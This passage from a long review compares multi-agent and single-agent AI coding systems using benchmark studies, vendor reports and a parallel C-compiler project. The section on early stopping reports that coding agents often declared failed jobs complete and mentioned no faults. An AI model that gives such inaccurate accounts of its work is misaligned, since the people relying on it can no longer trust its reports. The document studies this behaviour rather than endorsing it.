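| Co-Coder | 68.1%, $0.18, 442 s | 34.1%, $0.67, 1,315 s |

Co-Coder passed more tests than the single agent, cost less and finished sooner. Assigning one agent to each file cost 44% to 60% more than using a single agent and barely raised the score. On CodeProjectEval, Co-Coder's lead over the single agent tended to be larger on projects with more links between files (a correlation of 0.65), which supports the idea that dividing the work well matters. However, Co-Coder's repair step could explain part of its lead, since sending failures to the right agent may help even when the original division of work is ordinary.

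The Claude Code results are a weaker comparison. Li and colleagues avoided changing the models in commercial products because vendors may train their models to work with their own scaffolds, but here Claude Code ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. On one project it spent an average of $0.02 and passed no tests, so it probably stopped almost immediately. Co-Coder's advantage may also shrink with a stronger model. When almost every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and loses its speed advantage.

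### Giving each sub-agent its own files

Overwritten files were among the most common problems in Li and colleagues' runs. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, prevent them with git worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project. A manager agent works out which parts of the work depend on others and assigns each part to an "engineer" agent, which writes and tests it in its own copy. The manager then merges the changes into the main version, and any engineer whose change causes a conflict must fix it.

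Geng and Neubig also ran the team in one shared folder to measure the effect of the separate copies. They told the agents not to interfere with each other's files. The table gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite and on PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper and another model grades their work.

| Design | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
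| Team in a shared folder | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Team with separate copies | 59.1 | 63.3 |

On PaperBench, the team did worse than a single agent until each engineer had its own copy of the folder. Geng and Neubig think sharing a folder causes more trouble on PaperBench than on Commit0 because the manager has to work out the structure of the code from the paper, while Commit0 provides it.

With separate copies, the team beat the single agent on both benchmarks with all three models, by 3.6 to 25.6 points, at 1.7 to 4.3 times the cost. Geng and Neubig argue that a longer single run can't match this, because raising the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 barely changed its score. But Claude had used an average of only 67 steps on PaperBench and 85 on Commit0-Lite, so many of its runs ended before reaching the limit. A fairer test would give the single agent several attempts at each task.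 Four single runs on Commit0-Lite would cost about $7.60 per task, compared with $8.10 for the team, and the tests that come with each task would make it easy to pick the best result.

Separate copies don't correct bad planning. Geng and Neubig ran the team twice on minitorch, a machine-learning library. In one run, the manager assigned an engineer to a file that many of the tests depended on, and the team passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other, nobody worked on that file and the team passed 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent. Adding engineers didn't solve the problem either. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

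### Why parallel work often takes longer

Working in parallel should save time, but in most of these tests it didn't.

| Test | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on LoopsBench | 17.7 min | 18.8 min |
| Claude Code on LoopsBench | 74.8 min | 91.5 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum effort, web applications | 38.4 min | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort, web applications | 74.7 min | 174.1 min |
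| GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, plain prompt, lead waits | 1.9 min | 6.5 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with separate copies, Commit0-Lite | 11.5 min | 26.4 min |
| GPT-5 mini in Co-Coder, CodeProjectEval | 45.9 min | 21.9 min |

In Li and colleagues' study, sub-agents increased the average time in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Even among the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was faster in only 27.9%, and at least 20% faster in 12.6%.

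One reason is that the sub-agents often don't work at the same time. In about a quarter of all Codex runs with the feature on, the main agent used sub-agents but never had two active at once. In the web application test, Sol's main agent divided the work among parallel sub-agents within the first few minutes and then tested the result itself. Opus's main agent usually wrote down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders or testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the one before it, which helps explain why the Opus teams were so slow.

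Joining the parts also takes time. Geng and Neubig's engineers work in parallel, but the manager merges their changes one at a time, after tests. Co-Coder saves time by letting an agent start as soon as the files it needs are ready, rather than waiting for a whole group to finish. But its times exclude testing, so the full saving may be smaller.

Hurrying the agents can lower the quality of the result. In Samway and colleagues' tests, the Sol lead that kept working while its sub-agents ran was much faster than the one that waited, but scored about six points lower with the plain prompt. It often used partial results or ended the task before its sub-agents had finished. The longer prompt, which told it to collect every report first, closed the gap in score but roughly tripled the time. In Geng and Neubig's test on eight Commit0 projects, the agents' code passed 60.2% of tests in 61 minutes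 when the manager reviewed every round of work, and 54.0% in 32 minutes when all the agents were told to prioritise speed.

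## An experiment on why sub-agents help with whole programs

Comparing a product with and without sub-agents shows whether they help, but not why, because sub-agents change several things at once. They add spending, start each part of the job with an empty conversation, and may affect how the agent lays out its code. Lyu and colleagues tried to separate these effects by making some of the same changes to a single agent.

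### Ordinary runs on random tasks

The main experiment used Codex on 30 random tasks from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench, ten at each of three difficulty levels. The single agent received only the task. In the other set-up, an extra sentence let the main agent delegate and decide how to do so. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after four hours. The researchers saved the code every five minutes and ran the hidden tests on each copy, so they could compare the two set-ups after the same amount of time or spending.

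| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With sub-agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02, 27 min | 70.6%, $11.56, 19 min | +2.9 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69, 39 min | 77.4%, $18.32, 40 min | +1.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5%, $1.77, 18 min | 71.0%, $5.52, 24 min | +1.5 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50, 61 min | 84.2%, $14.30, 52 min | +4.7 |

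The percentages are the average share of tests passed, and all costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Sub-agents added 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. More than half of the largest gain comes from one task, hush, where the single agent passed 13% of the tests and the run with sub-agents passed 88%. The median gain with GPT-6.1 Sol was only 1.5 points.

At equal cost, sub-agents did not outperform a single agent. After spending $3 per task on NL2Repo, the single agent passed 67.1% of tests, compared with 31.5% with sub-agents. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stayed ahead until spending reached about $23 per task, roughly four times the cost of its own run. Runs with cheaper Luna sub-agents still cost more than the single agent and finished about two points lower on both benchmarks.

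Sub-agents did save time on NL2Repo, where they had 47.2% of tests passing after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. NL2Repo's tests import each module (a file that holds one part of the program) separately, so finished modules can pass tests before the rest of the program is done. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until the parts are connected. In the sub-agent setup, the main agent wrote the connecting file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent.

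Two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, which is more than the average difference between the designs. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the better design changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. On quinn, a networking library, sub-agents were ahead by 1.0 point the first time and 28.4 the second. Averages over all 30 tasks are steadier. Over both repetitions, sub-agents averaged 2.2 points higher and did better on 22 tasks, so there is probably a small real gain on ProgramBench. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the effect of using sub-agents runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 8.4.

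The gain was larger on hard ProgramBench tasks. From the oldest of the three models to the newest, the median gain was 2.0, 5.6 and 8.4 points on the ten hard tasks, and 1.7, 0.6 and 1.0 points on the other twenty. NL2Repo showed no such pattern, possibly because it provides no finished program that the sub-agents can run. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked for the causes of the gain on ProgramBench's hard tasks.

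### Checking the program before stopping

The researchers read 17 single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. The checks were narrow. On skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program with a working database. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, it merged normal output and error messages before comparing its program with the original, so it missed that its program sent error messages through the wrong channel. This error caused 56 to 75 hidden tests to fail in each run.

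If sub-agents help by making up for this, a single agent that checks more should do as well without them. Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the single agent's prompt. It begins "Before implementing, probe the reference executable across its whole public interface" (the reference executable is the finished program that the agent must rebuild). It then asks the agent to record the exact results for every command and option, and to check its own program against them before finishing. The table shows the results on 16 hard tasks, six of which were not in the random sample.

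| Model | Single agent | Gain with sub-agents | Gain with the sentence | Extra cost of sub-agents | Extra cost of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | 275% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | 291% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | 176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence gave the single agent 6.7 of the 8.8 points that sub-agents added. On atlas, a tool for managing database structure, the single agent passed 47% of tests for $2.20 without the sentence and 75% for $3.80 with it. Sub-agents passed 77% for $31.

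The sentence could replace sub-agents so cheaply because it served much the same purpose as GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-agents. In ten runs on five hard tasks, the main agent started 151 sub-agents. They ran the reference program and reported what it did, while the main agent wrote all the code in the final program.

However, four tasks (atlas, gittype, skeema and broot) account for 85% of the sentence's total gain. On the other eleven tasks with scores, the sentence added 1.4 points on average and sub-agents added 4.2. Part of that difference comes from one bad run on the gomplate task. Without gomplate, the figures are 3.2 and 4.4.

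It's also unclear whether checking is what helped, because the sentence asks for exploration before the agent writes any code as well as checks afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol compared its program with the original on the same input only slightly more often with sub-agents (a median of 17 times) than without (15). Exploring the original first may therefore matter more than checking at the end, which would agree with Samway and colleagues' finding that planning was the best stage to delegate on ProgramBench.

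The sentence had almost no effect on the two later models. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for 67 minutes on its own before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and passed 88% of atlas's tests. Lyu and colleagues argue that newer models check their own work for longer, which leaves less for sub-agents to add. The fall in the average gain from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points supports this, but the better model made sub-agents nearly redundant on only some of the hard programs. On the six tasks outside the random sample, the average gain from sub-agents fell from 15.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.9 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the ten tasks in the sample, the median gain rose, and six of them gained 8 to 10 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. The average does not show this rise because of a 28-point loss on quinn, where one sub-agent's code made every connection wait 30 seconds.

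The sentence also doesn't work everywhere. In dsh, an open-source scaffold from DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped just as early on atlas, gittype, skeema and broot, but adding the sentence didn't raise the average score. Each set-up had only one run per task. NL2Repo has no program to probe, so the researchers asked the agent to check every example in the specification instead. This lowered the score on all four hard tasks they tried, by 13 to 47 points. Sub-agents raised the score on three of the four, by 6 to 10 points.

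### Early stopping in other tests

Other researchers have found the same habit in agents that work alone. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models series of 5 to 15 programming jobs, each with a limit of two to four hours. Only 12% of the failed jobs came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of the failed jobs, the agent reported that the job was complete and mentioned no faults. *GameSWE* (2026) reports that in 70% of 617 failed attempts to change computer games, the agent submitted its work as complete, though it had no access to the running game.

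Giving an agent more time may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing sessions by the same model on the same job and found that they lasted about equally long. The main difference was what the agents checked their work against. On a task involving TLS, the protocol for encrypted connections, a successful agent built an existing set of conformance tests and fixed the faults it exposed, while an unsuccessful one tested its code only against another TLS program. An agent's own passing tests are also weak evidence that its code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), the average pass rate on hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's own final tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

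None of these results involves sub-agents, but they make early stopping a plausible cause of the gains on ProgramBench. They also suggest why checking worked there but not on NL2Repo, where the agent can check its work only against its own reading of the specification.

### Why another study found the largest gains on easy tasks

Samway and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, but found that the gain from sub-agents generally shrank as the tasks got harder. The most likely reason for the disagreement is how long the single agents worked. In Samway and colleagues' test, they ran at medium effort and stopped after about two minutes, which probably left plenty for sub-agents to find even in a simple program. Lyu and colleagues used a much higher effort setting. Their single agent worked for 39 minutes and passed an average of 85% of tests on the easy and medium tasks, compared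 with 59% on the hard ones, so sub-agents had little left to add except on hard tasks.

The number of sub-agents is a less likely reason. Li and colleagues found that commercial products start an average of 15.8 sub-agents on harder tasks and 6.7 on easy ones, while Samway's teams normally had at most five. But when Samway and colleagues raised the limit to twenty, the scores hardly changed. Their teams may have stopped too soon on hard programs as well, since they too worked for only a few minutes on average. Running both designs at several effort settings would test this explanation, but neither group did so.

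### Starting again with an empty conversation

To rule out early stopping, Lyu and colleagues ran another experiment, telling the agent to continue every time it stopped until its time ran out. It covered three hard tasks: delta, which shows the differences between versions of a file; lightningcss, which shrinks web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity.

The single agent had up to 20 hours. The set-up with sub-agents usually had four hours, because it spent several times as much per hour. Its main agent also had stronger instructions to use sub-agents, up to 20 of them, and to give each its own module. Sub-agents now wrote much of the code on some tasks, such as delta, where they wrote 94% of the lines.

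| Task, GPT-5.6 Sol | Single agent, end of run | With sub-agents, end of run | Scores at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2%, 20 h, $260 | 91.5%, 8.5 h, $1,201 | 75.2% alone, 84.0% with sub-agents |
| lightningcss | 77.1%, 18.2 h, $435 | 77.7%, 4 h, $269 | 75.8% alone, 77.7% with sub-agents |
| solar | 66.4%, 8.4 h, $128 | 46.0%, 4 h, $73 | 56.4% alone, 45.7% with sub-agents |

The equal-cost scores were measured at $260 for delta, $269 for lightningcss and $48 for solar. On delta, the single agent led early at equal cost, but it then slowed down, and the sub-agents overtook it after $100 to $150 of spending.

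The single agent may slow down because of its accumulated conversation. Each sub-agent starts with an empty conversation, but a single agent can also be restarted with one. To test this explanation, the researchers took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and continued the work in two ways. One run kept the old conversation and compacted it as needed. The other cleared the conversation every three hours and started a new session on the existing files.

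The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks, each with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), but with GPT-5.6 Sol the lead was only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The final scores were close in every comparison except delta with GPT-6.1 Sol, where the fresh sessions ended clearly higher.

On that task, the only unfinished job listed in the old conversation was matching the original program's syntax highlighting. Over the next hour, 52 of the agent's 55 comparisons with the original were about highlighting, and it passed no more tests than before. Only one of its 173 failing tests involved highlighting different languages. In the two fresh sessions, the agent read the notes and the manual, tried many more features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests in the same time.

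GPT-5.6 Sol had got stuck on delta in a similar way. After six hours, its program matched all 34 examples that came with the task. The agent then generated random inputs and used 79% of its edit-and-test cycles in the last six hours fixing failures on them. Each cycle gained an average of 0.006 hidden tests, compared with 0.69 in the first six hours. The agent compacted its context 15 times, but every summary recorded exactly which generated case it was working on, so the unproductive goal carried over each time.

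This problem is different from distraction by old text, which the experiments on context length tested for. Those experiments probably would not have detected it, because most of their runs were far shorter. The evidence for it is still thin, since the large benefit of a fresh start appeared on one task with one model, compared with a single resumed run.

The researchers also gave the same late code to a new session with sub-agents. This session improved the program sooner than the fresh single-agent sessions did. At equal cost, however, the two approaches were within about 2.3 points of each other with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the sub-agents were about 1.5 points behind with GPT-6.1 Sol. Once a program exists, clearing the conversation seems to improve it about as much per dollar as adding sub-agents does.

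### One file or many

When GPT-5.6 Sol worked on delta, fresh sessions still left it 5.5 to 8.7 points below a run that had used sub-agents from the start and spent the same amount. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference comes from how the agents organised the code. The single agent had put all 7,728 lines in one file. The sub-agents had written 22 files, the largest of which held 12% of the lines, and their functions were simpler on average.

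Yang and colleagues noted when they released ProgramBench that models, unlike human programmers, prefer to write a program as a single large file. In the long runs, GPT-6.1 Sol divided its code more, with a median of 21 files across the three tasks, but on delta it still put 89% of its lines in one file. Delta was also the only task where sub-agents finished with clearly higher scores at equal cost with both models.

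This link is only a correlation, and some of the other long runs don't fit it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent also wrote one file on lightningcss and solar, yet it roughly tied on lightningcss and won on solar. In the ordinary runs on 20 tasks, the difference in score between the two designs was almost unrelated to the difference in their number of files (correlation 0.10).

Broader checking could also explain the delta result. In the first hour, the run with sub-agents compared 74 of the program's 85 features with the original, while the single agent compared 31. Twenty hidden tests cover merge conflicts, which arise when two people change the same lines. The single agent first looked at this feature after about 92 minutes and mostly tried ordinary examples. It passed 5 of the 20 tests, and the run with sub-agents passed 18.

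Delta may not be typical either. The researchers chose it because, when the long runs began, it had the lowest single-agent score and the largest gain from sub-agents. They also checked whether the stronger instructions alone explained the gain. After four hours on delta, single agents passed 54.1% of tests without the instructions and 57.6% with them, while sub-agents passed 67.9%. The instructions therefore account for at most about a quarter of the lead. Testing the effect of modular code by itself would mean telling a single agent to divide its program into files and keeping everything else the same.

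### How one edit breaks other features

On solar, the run with sub-agents ended 20 points below the single agent, partly because the main agent edited code that every Solidity program passes through. It added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Import statements, which bring in code from other files, contain this pattern, so the compiler began to reject valid programs. The main agent then ran 27 tests, but they all used programs written on one line, so none could expose the fault. It later added another faulty check in the same way.

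These edits account for 138 of the 434 tests that the single agent passed and the run with sub-agents failed. The other 296 never passed at any point in that run, which also stopped early because its main agent received no further prompt after 2.3 hours. Two more runs with sub-agents scored 54% and 57%, so the usual gap is probably closer to 10 points than 20.

The researchers gave the faulty compiler to four new sessions, two with sub-agents and two without, and all four found the line-break fault within 38 minutes. The sessions had written their own multi-line test programs instead of reusing the old ones.

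Most of the breaks whose cause the researchers could identify came from an edit to shared code that affected other features, both in runs with sub-agents (15 of 22) and in single-agent runs (15 of 27). In 14 of the 15 cases with sub-agents, the agent had tested its edit, but never with an input that the edit broke. Only six of those 15 cases involved editing or calling a sub-agent's code, so poor coordination between agents isn't the whole explanation.

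Runs with sub-agents did more damage, though. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they permanently lost about 14 passing tests per hour, compared with 1.4 for single agents, but they also did far more work per hour, which gave them more chances to break something. Two of the 30 long runs with sub-agents ended with a program that didn't build, while all 38 single-agent programs built.

Modules can also fail when no agent writes the connection between them. In an additional experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. The libraries for debugging and for pausing functions needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. This missing connection accounts for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

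### The same comparison on Claude Code

Lyu and colleagues repeated part of the study on Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, using ten random tasks from each benchmark and one run per set-up. On ProgramBench, sub-agents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from three tasks, delta, solar and lightningcss, whose scores rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points. On six of the other tasks, the main agent started at most two sub-agents and the scores changed by no more than two points.

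On NL2Repo, the average fell from 94.4% with a single agent to 90.5% with sub-agents, because the hidden tests for one task needed helper functions that the run with sub-agents had left out. On the other nine tasks, the averages were 94.0% with a single agent and 94.5% with sub-agents.

Opus also sometimes stopped too early. On atlas, it stopped after an hour at 81.7%, then reached 91.1% when told to keep working. With the probe sentence, it reached 91.5%. But in another run without the sentence, it worked the full four hours and reached 91.7%.

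Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-agents, Opus's often wrote parts of the program. In long runs on solar, Opus reached 91.5% with sub-agents after four hours and 81.3% alone after eight. It also scored higher with sub-agents on delta, 81.3% to 78.4%. Across the two tasks, the runs with sub-agents cost about twice as much on average. In six pairs of shorter runs on the same tasks, Opus was always ahead with sub-agents after two hours. A single agent that worked for four hours caught up on average, scoring 66.5% to the sub-agents' 70.5% on delta and 71.4% to their 69.6% on solar. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs. All the evidence for fresh sessions comes from Codex, because the researchers didn't test them on Claude Code.

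## Reports from deployed systems

Companies that run agents on real work learn things that benchmarks don't measure, such as which designs their engineers still use after several months. But they rarely keep the rejected design running for comparison. They also choose which projects to write about, and most sell models or agents. So their reports are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice than of how much better one design is than another.

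### The disagreement in 2025

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an article called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes its two principles. The first is that agents should share their full trajectories, because individual messages leave too much out. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

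The article's example was a clone of the game Flappy Bird. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, explains that two agents that build different parts without seeing each other's work produce parts that don't match. Giving both agents the full task doesn't solve this, because a description of a game leaves many small choices open, such as the drawing style, and each agent makes those choices alone. This is harder to fix than the incomplete handoff in the pylint example, because an agent may not notice that it has chosen a style and so may not report it.

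In an article by its co-founder Walden Yan, Cognition concluded that "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems", but limited the claim to 2025. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a summary of a session in which Yan discussed the argument, compares passing work between agents to a game of telephone.

Anthropic seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in the same month. Its *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 that sent sub-agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 to search for information. On the company's internal test of research tasks, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The sub-agents split up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched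 slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

Anthropic also analysed what made agents succeed on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve a problem. By the company's figures, agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

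These results don't show that a team does better for the same money, since a single agent that spent as much might do nearly as well on searches it had time to finish. Anthropic also noted that most coding work has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. The two companies disagreed less than their headlines suggested, because Anthropic's sub-agents collected separate facts, which rarely conflict, while Cognition was worried about agents writing parts of one program.

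### Cognition allows more readers but one writer

Cognition (2026) announced on 22 April that it had changed its view and built a few multi-agent features into Devin. Yan's new article describes a narrower class of system that works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents can search, review and advise, but only one at a time changes the code. Implicit choices about style and edge cases are still a concern, which this rule works around.

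The software company ZenML summarises what Cognition runs for its customers. One product, Devin Review, finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe. Cognition also sends work to models from different vendors and uses manager agents to direct others on week-long tasks spanning several pull requests. Communication between agents remains a problem, because models still need training in how to delegate and what to pass on.

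The bug counts suggest that a separate reviewer is useful, but Devin might have found some of the same bugs by rechecking its own work. A separate reviewer can also run on a different model. Cognition trained a small model, SWE-check, to detect bugs, and in the company's own tests it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and ran about ten times as fast.

Cognition's rule agrees with the controlled experiments. Sub-agents that wrote no code did well in BOAD and on ProgramBench, and shared files caused many of the problems in commercial products. Another way to avoid these problems is to give each sub-agent its own copy of the project, as in Geng and Neubig's test.

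### Anthropic's advice to use fewer sub-agents

Anthropic spent much of 2026 adding features for teams of agents. *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent*, by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), lists an experimental "agent teams" feature released with Claude Opus 4.6 and "dynamic workflows" released with Opus 4.8. The outlet was therefore surprised in September when Anthropic published a design for shopping assistants that recommended a single agent.

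Anthropic's article *Building agents* (Diane Sarkis, 22 October 2026) extends this advice to other business systems. The company's Applied AI team compared designs at several large customers and found that a single agent with "skills" often produced better results than a team of sub-agents or one agent with a very long prompt. It also often cost less and responded faster.

A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of job. The agent normally sees only a short description of it. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the full text enters the context only when the agent uses the skill. A developer could, for instance, turn the instructions of MASAI's Issue Reproducer into a skill for writing reproduction tests. The agent would load it after reading the issue, write the test, and then repair the bug with everything it had learned still in its context. Tool search is similar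 in that the agent sees only short descriptions of the tools until it needs one.

Skills provide specialised instructions without a handoff, but everything the agent reads while using a skill stays in the conversation, whereas a sub-agent would return only its report. Skills can therefore replace sub-agents whose main purpose is specialisation, but they're less useful for keeping a long search out of the main context.

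Anthropic gives three reasons for preferring one agent.

- An agent that has seen the results of every earlier step can connect them, while an orchestrator has only a series of summaries.
- Loading instructions and tools on demand keeps the prompt short, which removes a common reason for dividing the work. Anthropic has cut Claude Code's own system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, partly in this way.
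- Models have become more capable since Claude Opus 4.5, so they need less help from a fixed structure.

The article also describes how large organisations end up with too many sub-agents. Each department builds its own, and a central team then puts an orchestrator on top, so the system copies the organisation chart. The sub-agents overlap, and nobody is responsible for the whole set. Each department adds its own rules to a shared prompt until the rules conflict, and tests only its own part. One company found that about a dozen specialist sub-agents made its customer-facing system slow and inconsistent in tone. Anthropic reports that another of its customers compared a multi-agent system with a single agent and found the single agent roughly twice as fast.

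Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when a single agent measurably gets worse because its context has grown too large, or when several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that isn't needed afterwards. It also recommends them when a single agent struggles to choose the right tool or has conflicting instructions. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), on the German trade site KIberblick, adds that Anthropic advises dividing the work by what each agent needs to know rather than by subject. Good candidates for sub-agents are independent searches, components with clear interfaces, and checks by an agent that hasn't seen how the work was done.

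Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and we can't tell how many others tried the change and gained nothing. Its financial interest is also mixed. Advising customers to use fewer tokens may reduce its sales, but a cheaper and faster agent is easier to sell, and the article promotes Anthropic's own migration kit. KIberblick also points out the advertising and notes that nobody has independently shown that the kit works.

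The method in the article is more useful than the results. Anthropic advises customers to start with about ten test tasks that have known good answers, then merge one sub-agent at a time and look at which individual tasks start to fail. In one example, a customer support agent became faster after the merger but began to answer a question about a delivery date itself, instead of having a shipping specialist look the date up. An average score could easily hide a failure like this. Customers should also run each task more than once, because in another example a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

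### Why customer service differs from coding

Many of Anthropic's examples come from customer service and shopping, where the parts of a job depend heavily on one another. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, a Chinese report on the shopping design, a single request to return an item can involve the customer's order history and current basket, as well as the shop's catalogue. Separate sub-agents would each have to fetch this information or pass the customer back and forth. Each handoff would also add seconds to the customer's wait.

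The same report lists two exceptions: a self-contained research job that requires a lot of reading and returns a short conclusion, and an existing specialist system with strict legal requirements, which should take over the conversation completely. 智东西 reports that retailers using Anthropic's shopping agent saw baskets grow by up to 35%. That might be evidence that the agent increases sales, but not that a single agent sells more than a team would.

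A coding agent differs because most of its progress is in the project's files, where any sub-agent can read it. Users will also often wait longer for code than for an answer about a delivery. Anthropic's advice for programmers is accordingly more favourable to sub-agents. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* warns that long sessions fill up with old files and abandoned ideas, which slow the agent and raise the cost. In its example of adding a feature to a large project, the main agent writes the feature while sub-agents find out how an existing service handles logins or look for a shared function that formats dates. These jobs need little background and have short answers.

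Anthropic is much less positive about giving each stage of the work to a different agent. Its *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that built separate agents for planning, execution, review and revision. The agents lost context at each handoff and spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The supervisor design in Agha and Miqdad's test had similar problems.

Sierra, which builds agents for other companies, made a similar change internally. 虎嗅网's *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), an essay by the Chinese developer Chi Jianqiang, reports that Sierra had separate agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales. Employees had to work out which one to ask, and jobs involving several departments lost their context, so Sierra merged the agents into one called Pinecone. The account is second-hand and covers general office work, not just engineering.

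Chi is also sceptical of very long runs by one agent. An agent that gets each decision right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. This calculation is too pessimistic for coding, because an agent can notice a failed test and correct an earlier mistake, but it applies better to mistakes that no test reveals.

### Sixteen agents writing a C compiler

The most striking report in favour of parallel agents is *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

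The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions. The agents used 2 billion input tokens and generated 140 million output tokens, at a total cost of just under $20,000. Each session averaged about $10 and a million input tokens. If all 16 agents ran the whole time, a single agent working at the same pace would have needed about 32 weeks.

There was no orchestrator. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project and repeated the same cycle.

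1. It chose a task, usually the next obvious problem, and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git made the second one choose another.
2. It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the text file. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually sort this out.
3. The scaffold started a new session with an empty context.

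Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project because each session began with no memory of the last. He also kept the test output short so it wouldn't fill their contexts. Some agents had special roles. One merged duplicate code, another wrote documentation, and a third reviewed the design from the viewpoint of a Rust programmer.

Dividing the work was easy while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents each tried to compile a different small open-source program. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

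Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the agent compiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also needed a way to find those pairs.

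Besides checking the answers, GCC therefore split one large task into many small ones, and a human had to think of using it that way. ProgramBench also provides a finished program for comparison, but a team writing a new product usually has none. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and the $20,000 doesn't include that work.

The compiler has serious gaps. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its own assembler and linker, which complete the translation into a runnable program, still had bugs. Even with every optimisation on, the programs it produces are slower than GCC's with optimisation off. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but the problem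 continued to limit progress.

Willison (2026) describes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. Lattner was generally impressed and argued that the design and long-term care of software matter more when AI automates coding.

Carlini's project shows that parallel agents can build a very large program, but it had no single-agent version for comparison. It also combined parallel work with frequent fresh starts, which can help a single agent too. The model also mattered, because Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models and Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites. That compiler still couldn't compile any large real program.

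### What individual users have measured

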